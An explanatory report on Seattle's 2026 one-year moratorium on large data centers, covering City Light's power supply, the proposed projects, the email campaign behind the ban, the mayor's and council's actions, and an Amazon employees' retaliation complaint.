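# Mayor Katie Wilson, the email campaign and Seattle's 2026 data center moratorium

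## Seattle, its electric utility and what happened in 2026

In June 2026 the city of Seattle, Washington, placed a one-year moratorium (a temporary legal ban) on permit applications for large new data centers, which are buildings that house computers for storing and processing data. The matter had become public on April 10, when the Seattle Times published Greg Kim's *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle*. Four companies had approached the city-owned electric utility, Seattle City Light, about five sites with a combined maximum demand of 369 megawatts. By April 24 an online campaign had sent city leaders more than 54,000 emails, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Mayor Considers Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mayor Katie Wilson had already responded on April 18, writing in her *Statement on data centers* (2026) that the city was exploring a moratorium. The council passed one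 by nine votes to none on June 9 and Wilson signed it on June 11, according to the clerk's record of the Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026). In July the council adopted separate electricity terms for large data centers. As of early December 2026 the moratorium is still in force, and it will lapse in June 2027 unless the council renews it or ends it sooner. Two projects are going ahead because their developers filed before it applied, as Krieg (2026) reported in *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center*. On November 30 Governor Bob Ferguson announced a push for statewide rules but did not call for a statewide moratorium, according to Sundberg (2026) in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*.

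### What data centers do, and why new ones are larger

A data center holds rows of servers, which are computers that run programs and store data for people elsewhere. The same data center may provide a hospital's records, a shop's website and a chatbot's answers. It also has storage and network equipment, cooling machinery, batteries to bridge a power failure and, usually, backup generators. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and removing that heat takes additional electricity.

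Artificial intelligence has made data centers larger. Training a large AI model means splitting a calculation across thousands of specialized chips. Each chip draws far more power than an ordinary server processor, and the chips are placed close together because they have to exchange results constantly. According to a bill in the Washington State Legislature, data centers were growing larger to support AI and were the largest source of expected growth in electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers worldwide used about 415 million megawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of all electricity. The Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle* cites that estimate, along with a growth rate of 12 percent a year over the previous five years.

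Data centers also differ in who uses them. The owner of a colocation data center rents space and power to many customers. The Missouri company TierPoint runs one in KOMO Plaza, near the Space Needle, according to CoStar's *Amazon's hometown set to become biggest city to ban data center development*. In the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*, Councilmember Eddie Lin, the moratorium's main sponsor, said that Seattle's smaller colocation sites process data for 911 call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer research.

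At the other extreme, a single technology company builds a site for its own use. Meta is building one in El Paso, Texas. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, lists it at 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), about as much as all of City Light's customers use on average. Colocation is a business arrangement, so a colocation site can also be large. Digital Realty plans a six-story colocation building in downtown Seattle, and Krieg points out that it is large enough that the moratorium would have blocked it if the company had filed later.

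### Megawatts, megavolt-amperes and peak demand

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, equal to one million watts. A machine that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy.

A megavolt-ampere (MVA) measures the electrical capacity that a site needs, meaning the voltage multiplied by the current that wires and transformers have to carry. On an alternating-current grid the voltage and the current can fall slightly out of step. Some of the current then does no useful work, but the equipment still has to carry it. Engineers call the ratio between the two measures the power factor:

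MW = MVA × power factor

Seattle's ordinance applies the term "data center" only to facilities with a capacity above 20 MVA. In practice this means about 20 MW, because a data center's power factor is usually close to 1. At a power factor of 0.95, for example, a 20 MVA load draws 19 MW.

Seattle City Light sold 8.94 million MWh in 2024, according to its *Fingertip Facts*, an average of about 1,020 MW. Krieg cites a slightly higher average of 1,100 MW from the Seattle Times. That is close to the average of about 1,120 MW that City Light's dams and supply contracts provided in 2024, based on the total of 9.85 million MWh in Seattle City Light's *2026 Integrated Resource Plan* (2026). Some of that power is lost as heat in the wires before it reaches paying customers.

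Demand from City Light's customers peaked at 2,027 MW on January 12, 2024, according to Seattle City Light's *2024 Annual Report*, about twice the average. A utility needs enough supply and enough wire for the hours that strain its system most, which in Seattle come during winter cold snaps. Because a data center runs day and night, 20 MW of steady data center load adds about 20 MW to both average demand and the winter peak, unless the operator cuts back when the grid is short of power.

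Officials and reporters often translate megawatts into homes, and their figures clash badly:

| Who made the comparison | Load | Homes | Implied use per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle City Light | 10 MVA | 2,000 | about 5 kilowatts |
| KIRO 7 | 20 MVA | 16,000 | about 1.25 kilowatts |
| Seattle City Council | 369 MW | 300,000 | about 1.2 kilowatts |

The first comparison comes from Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026), the second from KIRO 7's *Seattle passes one-year data center moratorium* and the third from the council's releases. City Light's sales figures suggest that all three understate the number of Seattle homes that would use the same amount of power. The utility's 460,925 residential customers used an average of about 0.76 kilowatts each in 2024, so 10 MW of constant load would match roughly 13,000 of them. The utility's figure of 5 kilowatts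 may describe a home's peak use, but it is much too high as an average. City Light's residential customers together averaged about 350 MW, slightly less than the five proposed data centers would have drawn at full load.

Some smaller utilities face much larger proposals relative to their size. Cheyenne Light in Wyoming has a record peak of 439 MW and is working on 3,000 MW of near-term data center projects, according to Howland (2026), in *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout*. The 369 MW proposed in Seattle was less than a fifth of the city's peak.

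### Seattle City Light and its power supply

City Light dates from 1902 and is a department of the city government. It has no shareholders and gets its money from customers' bills, not taxes, so customers pay if it spends badly or has to buy expensive power. At the end of 2024 it had about 513,500 customers in an area with some 983,000 residents. The area extends past the city limits, north into parts of Shoreline and Lake Forest Park and south into parts of Tukwila, Renton, Burien, Normandy Park and SeaTac. It also includes some unincorporated King County land.

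About 77 percent of City Light's power is hydroelectric, according to the Seattle City Light resource plan. In a typical year, half of that comes from the utility's own dams on the Skagit and Pend Oreille rivers. City Light buys the other half from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells the output of 31 federal hydroelectric projects. City Light's own plants have a capacity of 2,048 MW, more than half of it at Boundary Dam on the Pend Oreille, but their output depends on rain and snow. In 2024 they produced 4.54 million MWh, an average of about 517 MW, or a quarter of their capacity. Recent years of drought and low snowpack have forced City Light to buy power on the wholesale market, and Kim reports that these purchases used up its savings and contributed to higher rates.

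Seattle's electricity supply was under pressure before anyone proposed a large data center. Seattle City Light expects its average load to grow by 13 percent over ten years and its winter peak by 19 percent, as people switch to electric cars and electric heating. Kim also reports that the utility needs to nearly double its maximum generation by 2033. That increase is much larger than the growth in demand, probably because most of the new capacity would be wind, and wind farms usually produce well below their rated output. City Light's 2024 plan included 1,825 MW of new capacity by 2033, compared with the 2,048 MW it owns now. The utility's planners also found that the cold snaps and heat waves that raise demand tend to bring little wind and weak sun.

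### Why developers look at Seattle

Data centers use electricity around the clock, so it is a large part of their running costs. Old dams produce power cheaply, and City Light calls its supply among the cleanest and lowest-cost in the nation. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle mayor responds to growing concerns surrounding data center proposals* describes a video in which Evan Sutton of Troublemakers, one of the groups behind the email campaign, said the companies wanted to build in Seattle because of its "traditionally cheap hydropower".

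Price is a plausible reason, but not the only one. Developers have usually built where land and electricity are cheap, often far from cities, and many of those places have no more power available. Pat Lynch, who leads the data center team at the real estate firm CBRE, told Kim that availability is now as important as cost. According to GeekWire, this shortage is why developers have turned to cities with their own utility resources. Seattle is an unusually strong example because its dams often generate more power than the city needs, though not reliably in dry years.

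The cheap power is also limited. Customers paid for the existing system over decades, and City Light cannot get more power on the same terms. To serve a large new load, it has to buy newer, more expensive supply. For this reason, large data centers pay the cost of serving them under the July electricity terms, rather than the system's average cost.

Seattle already has about 30 data centers, most of them fairly small, and the moratorium does not close any of them. Kim writes that the five proposed sites could use nearly ten times as much power as the existing ones, which implies that the 30 together draw roughly 40 MW, or a little over 1 MW each. The council's April release placed the existing data centers across the city, but the City of Seattle's *Ordinance 127447* (2026) refers to "several" smaller data centers, all downtown.

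### What the mayor and the council can do

Katie Wilson is a community organizer who co-founded the Transit Riders Union, a Seattle group that campaigns for better public transport. She defeated the incumbent mayor, Bruce Harrell, in November 2025 and took office in January 2026. She does not oppose AI as such, and *Mayor Wilson releases vision for AI that enhances human flourishing*, from the Seattle Mayor's Office, sets out a plan for the city to lead in "responsible AI tools".

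As mayor, Wilson runs the city's departments, including City Light, although she told the Guardian that she first heard of the data center proposals from the press. She also runs the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections, whose staff judge permit applications against the city's land use code. The mayor cannot refuse a permit to a project that meets the code. To stop applications altogether, the city had to change the law, which takes a council vote. The mayor can propose a bill and sign or veto what the council passes, but six of the nine members can override a veto.

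Lin and Council President Joy Hollingsworth introduced the moratorium on May 19, the land use committee backed it 5–0 on June 3, and the full council passed it on June 9. The council declared an emergency so that the ban would take effect immediately, because more companies could have filed during the usual waiting period. An emergency ordinance needs at least seven votes, three quarters of the council, and the mayor's approval, so the ban took effect when Wilson signed it. In a resolution from Councilmember Debora Juarez, adopted the same day as the moratorium, the council also asked city departments to study the effects of data centers. A resolution of this kind states policy but does not change the land use code.

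The process for setting electricity rates is similar. City Light calculates how much revenue it needs and proposes rates, and the council sets them by ordinance. An earlier rate bill, the City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to the City Light Department*, was based on average increases of 5.4 percent in both 2025 and 2026. The July 2026 ordinance raises rates by 9.5 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, and includes the new terms for large data centers.

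The council's land use law applies only within the city limits, but the electricity rates it sets apply wherever City Light delivers power. By late May the companies were still considering three of the five projects, including one in Tukwila, just south of Seattle, according to Sundberg (2026), in *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash*. The moratorium could not stop a data center there, but its owner would have to accept City Light's new terms to get power from the utility.

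## The five data centers proposed to Seattle City Light

When Kim disclosed the five proposed data centers on April 10, 2026, the four companies behind them had only made inquiries to City Light. The data centers would have a combined maximum demand of 369 MW. Andy Strong, who oversees engineering and project delivery at the utility, told Kim that the projects would strain its staff as well as its power supply, because it has a limited number of engineers and project managers. Strong expected the utility's new contract terms to make the companies find their own electricity and pay for any grid upgrades. City Light would not name the companies or give the addresses, citing nondisclosure agreements.

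About a week later, Strong named three of the four companies in a radio interview, on which MyNorthwest based its article *Seattle AI data center boom could strain power supply, raise rates*. Prologis, of San Francisco, is a real estate investment trust that invests in logistics buildings. Equinix, of Redwood City, California, is an internet and data center company. Sabey, of Tukwila, develops and runs data centers for multiple tenants. None of them is known for developing AI. Strong said they could be working with big technology companies but did not name any. The campaign and several councilmembers called the projects AI data centers. Given the projects' size, that is a reasonable guess about who would have rented the space.

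### From an inquiry to a permit

An inquiry commits neither side to anything. A developer gives the utility an address and the amount of power it wants, and engineers work out how they could deliver it. Jenn Strang, City Light's media relations manager, said in South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* (2026) that the developers had chosen the addresses and that the utility "had no say in where." City Light was examining the requests together in a "cluster study." Strong described this as a planning exercise with very preliminary designs, and said it was meant to give developers a rough idea of the cost so they can decide whether to continue. By April 10 the utility had sent the companies estimates for the grid upgrades.

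The next step would have been a formal request for service, followed by a service agreement. No company had filed a request, and Strang called the plans "all in the conjecture stage." Permits are separate, and another local government issues them for sites outside Seattle. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Who pays for AI?*, City Light estimated that any of the projects would take years to complete. Even its ordinary new connections took a median of 54 weeks in 2024.

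Market analysts told Kim that developers propose many more data centers than they build, probably because they are looking for the best terms. Some utilities sort requests by stage for this reason. According to the consulting firm Brattle's overview, *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025), the Virginia utility Dominion Energy treats data center load as certain only once the customer has signed an electric service agreement. It treats projects with only a letter authorizing construction as less certain. The Seattle proposals had not reached either stage.

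This is why Wilson could write on April 18 that the city "has not authorized nor permitted any new data centers." The statement was accurate, but nothing in the law at that point stopped a developer from filing for a permit. The companies expected to decide within two or three months whether to apply for service.

### How five projects became three

One company canceled its plans within a week of Kim's article. City Light did not name the company, and Microsoft and Amazon both denied being it, according to Government Technology's *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*, a reprint of a Seattle Times follow-up. City Light then said the remaining four projects totaled 317 MW, which means the first company had wanted about 52 MW. On April 30, Sabey told the newspaper that it had withdrawn a request for 68 MW at its existing Tukwila campus. That left three projects from Equinix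 and Prologis, totaling 249 MW.

These figures are consistent with what City Light told FOX 13 when four projects remained, that individual projects ranged from 54 to 120 MW. With Sabey's at 68 MW, the other three work out at about 54, 75 and 120 MW, a total of 249 MW. It is unclear which of the three belongs to which company. Even the smallest of the original five, at about 52 MW, would have drawn more at full load than all of Seattle's existing data centers combined (roughly 40 MW).

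The locations are less certain. According to Sundberg, by late May two of the remaining sites were in SoDo, an industrial district south of downtown, and one was in Tukwila. In April, Strang had listed SoDo, Tukwila and Boulevard Park, which is also south of the city limits. Boulevard Park is close to Tukwila, so they may have been describing the same site, or Strang may have included the project that had already gone. In any case, at least two of the five proposed data centers were outside Seattle, and together accounted for at least a third of the 369 MW.

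The timing suggests that public opposition might have driven the two companies away. Both left within three weeks of the disclosure, and Sabey's withdrawal became public just before three councilmembers announced their moratorium proposal. But Sabey said that it knew about the discussions in Seattle and that internal design constraints had made the project impractical. A Seattle moratorium could not have blocked its Tukwila site. The companies had also just received City Light's cost estimates and faced the prospect of stricter contract terms, either of which could have ended a speculative project. The first company's reasons are unknown.

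The plans of Equinix and Prologis are also unclear as of early December. On June 17, City Light was still telling customers who had inquired about data centers what its proposed terms and rates might mean for them, according to Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026), the minutes of the utility's advisory panel. Of the two projects that entered the permit process before the moratorium, one is in SoDo and the other is the downtown building of Digital Realty, which was not among the three companies Strong named.

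### "A third of what the city uses"

Kim described 369 MW as roughly a third of what the city uses on an average day, and most later coverage repeated the comparison. Average use is about 1,100 MW, so the arithmetic is correct at 34 percent, but "the city" has to mean City Light's whole service area, including its suburbs.

The trouble is that the comparison sets the most that the data centers could ever draw against what everyone else draws on average. Kim noted that data center customers rarely operate at maximum load. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the five had averaged 70 percent of their maximum. They would then have used about 258 MW, or 23 percent of the city's average. Comparing the maximum with the city's record peak of 2,027 MW gives a still lower share:

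| Stage | Projects | Maximum demand | Share of average use | Share of record peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | 5 | 369 MW | 34% | 18% |
| After the first withdrawal | 4 | 317 MW | 29% | 16% |
| After Sabey's withdrawal | 3 | 249 MW | 23% | 12% |

The data centers' average use is best compared with City Light's average load to judge their share of the energy it has to supply over a whole year, and their peak use with its peak load to judge their share of the winter peak. "A third" is best read as an upper limit on their share of average load. The proposed demand was still very large for a utility whose planners were already struggling to find new supply.

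Some news coverage also kept using the original figures after Sabey withdrew. On May 15, two weeks after the withdrawal became public, Axios' *Seattle weighs pause on large data centers* (2026) still gave the total as 369 MW. On June 9, GeekWire described the projects as equal to about a third of the city's average use, although by then the share was under a quarter. Axios also wrote of 369 megawatts "per day," which confuses power with energy. A 369 MW load running for a full day would use 8,856 MWh.

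Other versions were less accurate. In Action Network's *No New Data Centers in Seattle*, the campaign's organizers wrote that the five projects would need 30 times as much energy as the existing data centers. Kim's figure was nearly 10 times. The organizers may have confused the multiple with the number of existing data centers, which is 30. At the June 17 meeting of City Light's advisory panel, a resident said that the projects could take up to a third of the energy used in Washington state, which has about eight times as many people as City Light serves.

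### Counting in homes

The comparisons with homes conflict mostly because some are based on average use and others on peak use. The council's ratio of about 1.2 kilowatts per home is close to an average American home's use over a year. The same ratio produces the figure of 16,000 homes for the moratorium's 20 MVA threshold, which KIRO 7 and an opinion piece, The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), both give. Rounding down to 1 kilowatt per home would give 20,000. Seattle homes use less than the national average, so the threshold is closer to the use of 26,000 homes in the city.

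At the 5 kilowatts per home that Seattle City Light uses, the same 20 MVA equals only 4,000 homes. This ratio seems to reflect peak demand, because it is close to the one Snohomish PUD, which serves the county north of Seattle, uses for peak demand. Snohomish PUD equates a 2.5 MVA increase in peak demand with the demand of 400 single-family homes, or 6.25 kilowatts each. Engineers tend to use peak demand because a transformer has to handle the moments when the heating, the oven and the dryer are all running.

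Even as a measure of peak demand, City Light's 5 kilowatts per home looks too high, because homes do not all peak at the same time. Dividing the utility's entire record peak, including demand from offices, shops and factories, among its residential customers gives only 4.4 kilowatts each. Five kilowatts may fit a house with electric heating on a cold evening, but using it as the figure for every home understates the number of homes that would use as much power as a data center.

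City Light used a third ratio for solar power. According to the utility's minutes, its interim head, Rob Santoff, told the advisory panel in May that 87 MW of new solar capacity could power 24,000 homes, or 3.6 kilowatts of panels per home. Solar farms typically average about a quarter of their rated output, so each home would get roughly 0.9 kilowatts, which is close to average household use. Average use is also the more informative basis for comparing homes with a data center that runs day and night, and it supports the larger numbers of homes.

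### The nondisclosure agreements

Nondisclosure agreements initially kept the names of all four companies and all five locations from the public. Strong's interview revealed three of the names within about a week, but the exact addresses were still secret in late May. Residents of south Seattle and Tukwila therefore knew that companies were considering sites in their area, but not which streets or neighbors would be affected. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle, one of the groups behind the email campaign, complained to Sundberg that the public had learned of the proposals only through the Seattle Times.

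City Light told Kim that the agreements prevented it from sharing the details, but that doesn't explain why it signed them. Developers often have commercial reasons for secrecy. Landowners who know that a data center company wants their land can raise the price, and competitors who learn of a project can try to claim the same grid capacity. Hawkins (2026) reported in *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* that such agreements are common across the country. In Louisiana, local and state officials surprised residents by negotiating with a technology company under similar terms.

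The proposals became public early enough for Seattle to pass a moratorium before most of the companies applied for permits. If the sites had stayed secret until the companies applied, the council would have had little room to act, because Washington generally judges a complete application by the law in force when the developer filed it. There is a reasonable case for confidentiality at the inquiry stage, when many projects will never go ahead, but City Light is publicly owned, so its customers had a direct interest in what it was discussing.

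Eight of the nine people who commented at the advisory panel's April 22 meeting were worried about data centers, and several asked for more transparency about agreements with them, according to the Seattle City Light minutes. Six objected to a Sabey representative sitting on the panel, which reviews the utility's strategic plan and rates and sends its recommendations to the mayor and council. Several also objected to Sabey because US Immigration and Customs Enforcement leased office space from it. At the time, Sabey had not announced that it was withdrawing its own request to the utility for power.

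Wilson told the Guardian that she first heard of the proposals from the press. This is plausible, though surprising for a mayor who oversees the utility. Kim reported on April 10 that City Light planned to send its new large-load contract terms to the mayor's office "soon," which suggests that staff had not yet taken the matter to her. The utility's leadership was also changing. Wilson took office on January 2, and by January 21 she had decided to replace its general manager, Dawn Lindell, according to that day's Seattle City Light minutes. An interim manager took over immediately, and Santoff held the position by April 22.

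City Light had already been discussing data centers. At the same January meeting, a forecaster listed them among the biggest sources of uncertainty in future electricity demand. It is not clear whether the nondisclosure agreements kept staff from telling the mayor about the specific proposals, or whether staff thought the proposals were too preliminary to mention. Within two weeks of Kim's article, the utility had presented its large-load policy to the mayor's office and received approval to include it in the coming rate bill.

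## The email campaign and the mayor's response

The groups behind the emails had been organizing around AI and data centers since the fall of 2025, before any large project in Seattle was public. 350 Seattle campaigns on climate change, and Troublemakers is a climate group that trains people in nonviolent direct action. They worked with the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (Seattle DSA). At first the organizers wanted to help communities in central Washington that already faced data center proposals, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026).

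Their main activity was a series of public discussions, the People's Forums on AI. The first, on November 19, 2025, covered data centers, water and energy (Seattle DSA, Troublemakers and 350 Seattle, *AI People's Forum*, 2025). For a later session, in February 2026, the three groups planned discussions of workplace action and of state laws to limit the harm from data centers. In an October post, Troublemakers (2025) had called data centers "a climate disaster" but asked for guardrails on machine learning rather than an end to it.

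A network called Washington AI Resistance grew out of the forums. It supported several bills on AI and data centers in the state legislature's 2026 session, but most of them failed. The network survived, and Lauren Redfield of Seattle DSA told Common Dreams that its partnerships and mailing lists "existed before we needed them to." Olivia Rosane, who wrote the article, belongs to the network and to two of the three groups.

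### The letters and the video

Kim's article appeared on April 10. Six days later, according to Krieg's *Seattle City Council Announces Data Center Moratorium*, the organizers launched a letter-writing campaign. They used a form on Action Network, a website that lets supporters send letters to officials, and addressed it to the mayor and the city council. 350 Seattle sponsored it.

On the Action Network page, the organizers called for a moratorium, but they also wanted city leaders to say no "to these proposed data centers, and to any future ones," which is closer to a permanent ban than to the one-year pause the council adopted. The Guardian's *Seattle, home to Amazon and Microsoft, poised to pass moratorium* reports that activists chose a moratorium because they thought a pause would attract a larger coalition and might have the same result as a ban. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle argued that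 if an AI investment bubble burst during the year, developers would probably not build the data centers at all.

Evan Sutton of Troublemakers promoted the cause in a video that had more than 32,000 views on TikTok by April 18. Sutton told FOX 13 Seattle that electricity rates had soared for ordinary customers wherever companies had built large data centers, and that drought was making Seattle's hydropower less reliable. Sutton would personally prefer to shut down the largest data center operators everywhere, but told Sundberg that a pause followed by strong standards would be "a significant win."

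*Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (KIRO 7, 2026) gives the earliest count of the letters, more than 37,000 in about 30 hours. That count was already out of date when KIRO 7 published it on April 20, since Sutton had reported 54,000 on April 18. On April 21 the total was above 60,000, according to Krieg's *Seattle To Explore Moratorium On Data Centers*.

| Date | Messages | Where the count appeared |
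|---|---|---|
| About April 17 | over 37,000 | KIRO 7 |
| April 18 | over 54,000 | FOX 13 Seattle, from Sutton |
| April 21 | over 60,000 | Krieg |
| Early May | over 85,000 | Krieg |
| May 20 | 93,270 | Sundberg, from Jones |
| June 9 | over 98,000 | GeekWire, from councilmembers |

More than half of the 98,000 messages came in the first three days. The first 37,000 arrived at about 1,200 an hour. The average fell to about 1,200 a day between April 18 and May 20, then to under 250 a day until the vote.

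The organizers kept campaigning after three councilmembers announced the moratorium proposal on April 30. In its May newsletter, 350 Seattle set a goal of 100,000 messages and asked readers to send the link to five friends. The organizers continued partly because they distrusted what locals call the "Seattle Process," in which the city answers public pressure with a study group and then does little. Krieg cites a 2022 task force on new progressive taxes, none of which the council passed.

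### What the counts measure

News reports usually gave the totals without explaining what they counted. The 98,000 messages probably came from far fewer than 98,000 people, because the letters went to ten offices, those of the mayor and the council members. If each person who filled in the form sent one email to each office, about 9,800 people took part.

A figure from Councilmember Eddie Lin's office fits this closely. The office told The Guardian in early June that Lin had received more than 10,000 emails from local residents in favor of the moratorium. If all 98,000 messages had gone to every office, he would have received nearly ten times as many. The Seattle City Council's wording also fits. On April 30, when the organizers were counting more than 80,000 letters, the council wrote that it had received "thousands of emails." The one exact count, 93,270, is also a multiple of ten, although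 that would happen by chance one time in ten.

Alternatively, Lin's office may have received far more than 10,000 emails and counted only those from local residents, in which case most of the campaign's messages came from elsewhere or from people who wrote repeatedly. "Local" could have meant Lin's district, the whole city or the region. The simpler explanation is that roughly 10,000 people sent about ten emails each.

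That would still be a large response, equal to about 1 percent of the population of City Light's service area. Jones said the council told 350 Seattle it had received more comments on data centers than on all other issues combined during this council's term. This is a campaigner's secondhand account, but no official seems to have disputed that the volume was unusual.

The totals also don't show how many senders lived in Seattle. Anyone could watch Sutton's video, and the campaign had allies in other parts of the state. Some people outside the city had a direct interest, though, because the Seattle council sets the rates that City Light's suburban customers pay.

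The counts also don't separate form letters from original ones. A form letter takes a minute or two to send, so it is weaker evidence of strong feeling than one written from scratch. 350 Seattle made a similar point in the same newsletter, where it asked readers to write to Congress about a different issue and told them that personalized messages have "a much higher impact."

Several later accounts treated the number of messages as the number of residents. Common Dreams wrote that more than 98,000 "concerned residents" had sent letters, and Lin said in the council's June 9 release that the city had heard from "tens of thousands of residents." Gizmodo made a different mistake, reporting that the mayor and council as a group had received the 10,000 emails, which had gone to Lin's office.

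### Wilson's statements of April 18 and May 1

Wilson gave at least part of her first, four-sentence statement to Krieg on Friday, April 17, about a day after the letter campaign began, and posted the statement publicly on Saturday. She noted that the city had not approved any new data centers, acknowledged "understandably intense public alarm" at the prospect of them, and said she shared concerns about environmental justice, economic resilience and costs for ratepayers.

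In the last sentence of her response, Wilson wrote that her staff were working with City Light, the council and others to identify "long-term policy approaches, including exploring a moratorium on siting new centers." This committed her to considering a moratorium, but not to proposing or signing one. She gave no timetable and did not say how large a data center would have to be for a ban to apply, how long a ban would last or whether existing data centers could expand. Nor did she say what would happen to a developer who filed for a permit while the city was still exploring its options.

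Wilson's caution was reasonable because she had known of the proposals for only eight days and needed the council to pass any ban. It also left her free to settle for stricter electricity terms, which City Light had been working on before the proposals became public.

By May 1, the day after the three councilmembers announced their plans, Wilson had gone further. In the Seattle Mayor's Office's *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers* (2026), her administration said it was working with the council on a one-year moratorium. The ban would cover new or expanded data centers of 10 MW or more, about half the size threshold in the final ordinance. The statement also set out four further steps:

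- City Light would finish its policy for large loads, so that residents would not bear the extra costs of infrastructure and power.
- City Light and Seattle Public Utilities, which runs the water system, would propose rates within several months to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills.
- The city would make state regulation of large data centers a priority for the 2027 legislative session.
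- City staff would report on the economic impacts of data centers and on how to include them in emergency planning.

The ordinance cites this statement for its commitment to study economic impacts. The most interesting question for that study is where companies would build if Seattle permanently banned or restricted large data centers. If a ban only moved a data center to Tukwila, it would still be on City Light's grid, and if the data center moved to another state, it might run on dirtier power. Two weeks later, Joe Nguyen, head of the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, said in Axios (2026) that the projects could move elsewhere without much reduction in energy demand, and called the city's policies "more symbolic than they are functional."

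The rest of the May 1 statement was less relevant to Seattle. It reproduced background material from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, on air pollution, water use, carbon emissions and noise nationwide. Much of the emissions material concerns data centers that run on gas and coal, but most of City Light's power is hydroelectric.

Wilson was still undecided in June. She told The Guardian that the pause would let the city determine whether data centers are a "good use of urban land," and that it was unclear whether Seattle would ever want a large one. She also suggested that the city could require developers to invest in affordable housing or transit in exchange for approval.

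### Testimony before the vote

On May 19 a coalition of 26 environmental, labor and public health groups sent the council a letter supporting a moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *25+ Groups Call on City Council To Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, organized the letter with 350 Seattle, Troublemakers, Seattle DSA and the People's Tech Project. The signers included the Seattle Education Association, which is the teachers' union, and UNITE HERE Local 8, which represents hospitality workers. At least one, 350 Yakima Climate Action, was from outside the Seattle area. By the June 9 vote the letter had more than 50 signatures.

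The next morning the council's land use committee took public comment, limiting each speaker to one minute. According to the transcript in the Seattle City Council's *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026), 39 people had signed up. About 20 of them spoke about data centers, all critically, and most of the others had come to argue about a separate bill on environmental appeals. The Guardian reported that more than 50 people spoke for the moratorium on May 20 and none spoke against it. That figure probably includes speakers at the City Light committee's meeting the same afternoon.

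Jake Douglas of UNITE HERE Local 8 told the committee that home electricity bills in Portland had risen by 50 percent in a few years, almost entirely because of data centers, and that hotel and restaurant workers in Seattle could not afford a similar increase. Neil Patel, a former Google and Amazon employee on the board of the Georgetown Business Association, argued that a well-designed data center needs hardly any staff, so each property that became one would stop providing jobs and customers for nearby shops. Two speakers supported the bill but objected to its statement that data centers contribute to economic growth.

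This testimony was not independent of the email campaign. At least five of the speakers represented or helped lead groups that were organizing for the moratorium, and 350 Seattle had recruited attendees through its newsletter. The lack of any testimony against the moratorium is more telling. A representative of the Commercial Real Estate Development Association spoke at the same session, but only about the environmental appeals bill. Nguyen's criticism appeared in the press. GeekWire reports that none of the more than 50 people who testified before the final vote on June 9 spoke in favor of data centers. Many of them wanted a permanent ban.

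Technology workers were prominent throughout. Jones told the Guardian that a "huge number" had joined the campaign because people in Seattle now associate AI with losing their jobs. Members of the activist group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice testified in the week before the vote and again on June 9. They asked for renewable energy requirements and labor protections as well as the pause.

### The Amazon employees' complaint

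Three Amazon software engineers, Patrick Schloesser, Darius Irani and Liesl Wigand, later accused the company of retaliating against them for what they told the land use committee on June 3. Each had begun their testimony by citing a city law that bars employers from discriminating against workers for political speech. On June 10, the day after the council's vote, Amazon called each of them to a meeting with its Employee Relations staff, according to Field (2026).

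In a June 18 letter to the Seattle Office for Civil Rights, lawyers for the three employees wrote that a human resources employee had said in the meetings that he was investigating a concern about the testimony and that the investigation could lead to discipline. He told one of the three that this could include dismissal, Carrier Management (2026) reported. According to Halverson's *Amazon employees say they were interrogated over data center comments*, the employees' advocacy group accused Amazon of intimidation.

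Amazon replied that employees may not speak publicly about the company's commercial activities, and that it believed the three had done so. Schloesser called it "totally absurd" to think anyone would take him for an Amazon spokesperson. In an article the Fresno Chamber reposted, he said the three had made only "general statements" in support of the government's right to regulate data centers and AI.

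Fortune (2026) quotes Schloesser's testimony, in which he cited reports that Amazon was spending $200 billion on capital projects this year, mostly on data centers and AI, and said that its leaders had laid off 30,000 corporate employees in eight months. These remarks concern Amazon's business, but he presented the spending figure as already reported, and he was speaking to elected officials about a bill they were considering. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a company's rule on discussing its business can apply to political testimony that city law protects. If it can, employees would find it hard to testify about their own industry.

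### How far the emails caused the moratorium

Nearly everyone involved gives public pressure much of the credit. The Seattle City Council described its June 9 votes as a response to "immense public outcry," and Wilson said in the same release that she was glad the city had responded promptly to community concerns. Jones told Sundberg that campaigners had heard "over and over again" that the volume of messages was what motivated the council. But all of them benefit from that account, since elected officials like to look responsive and organizers want their members to believe that sending a letter works.

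The timing partly supports them. No official is known to have publicly proposed a moratorium in the first few days after Kim's article. The letters began on April 16, Wilson gave her statement to Krieg the next day, and the council had a proposal within two weeks. Jones called this "much faster than council normally moves."

The response was so fast that some officials were probably already open to the idea. Sutton said on April 18 that Lin and Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck had announced about two days earlier that they were exploring a moratorium. That would place their announcement around the day the campaign began. Lin told KIRO 7 that news of the proposals spurred him to act. Wilson told the Guardian that she and many councilmembers "were happy to move toward a moratorium," especially knowing how much public support it had. Her account suggests that the emails encouraged her rather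 than pressured her into it.

Councilmember Debora Juarez, who chairs the committee overseeing City Light, had begun working on data centers even earlier. Council President Joy Hollingsworth told Krieg in April that Juarez had been working on them for three months. KIRO 7 described this as work on a bill, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Considers 365-Day Data Center Moratorium*, Juarez wrote the resolution calling for studies after several months' work. Her earlier work therefore explains the resolution better than it explains the ban.

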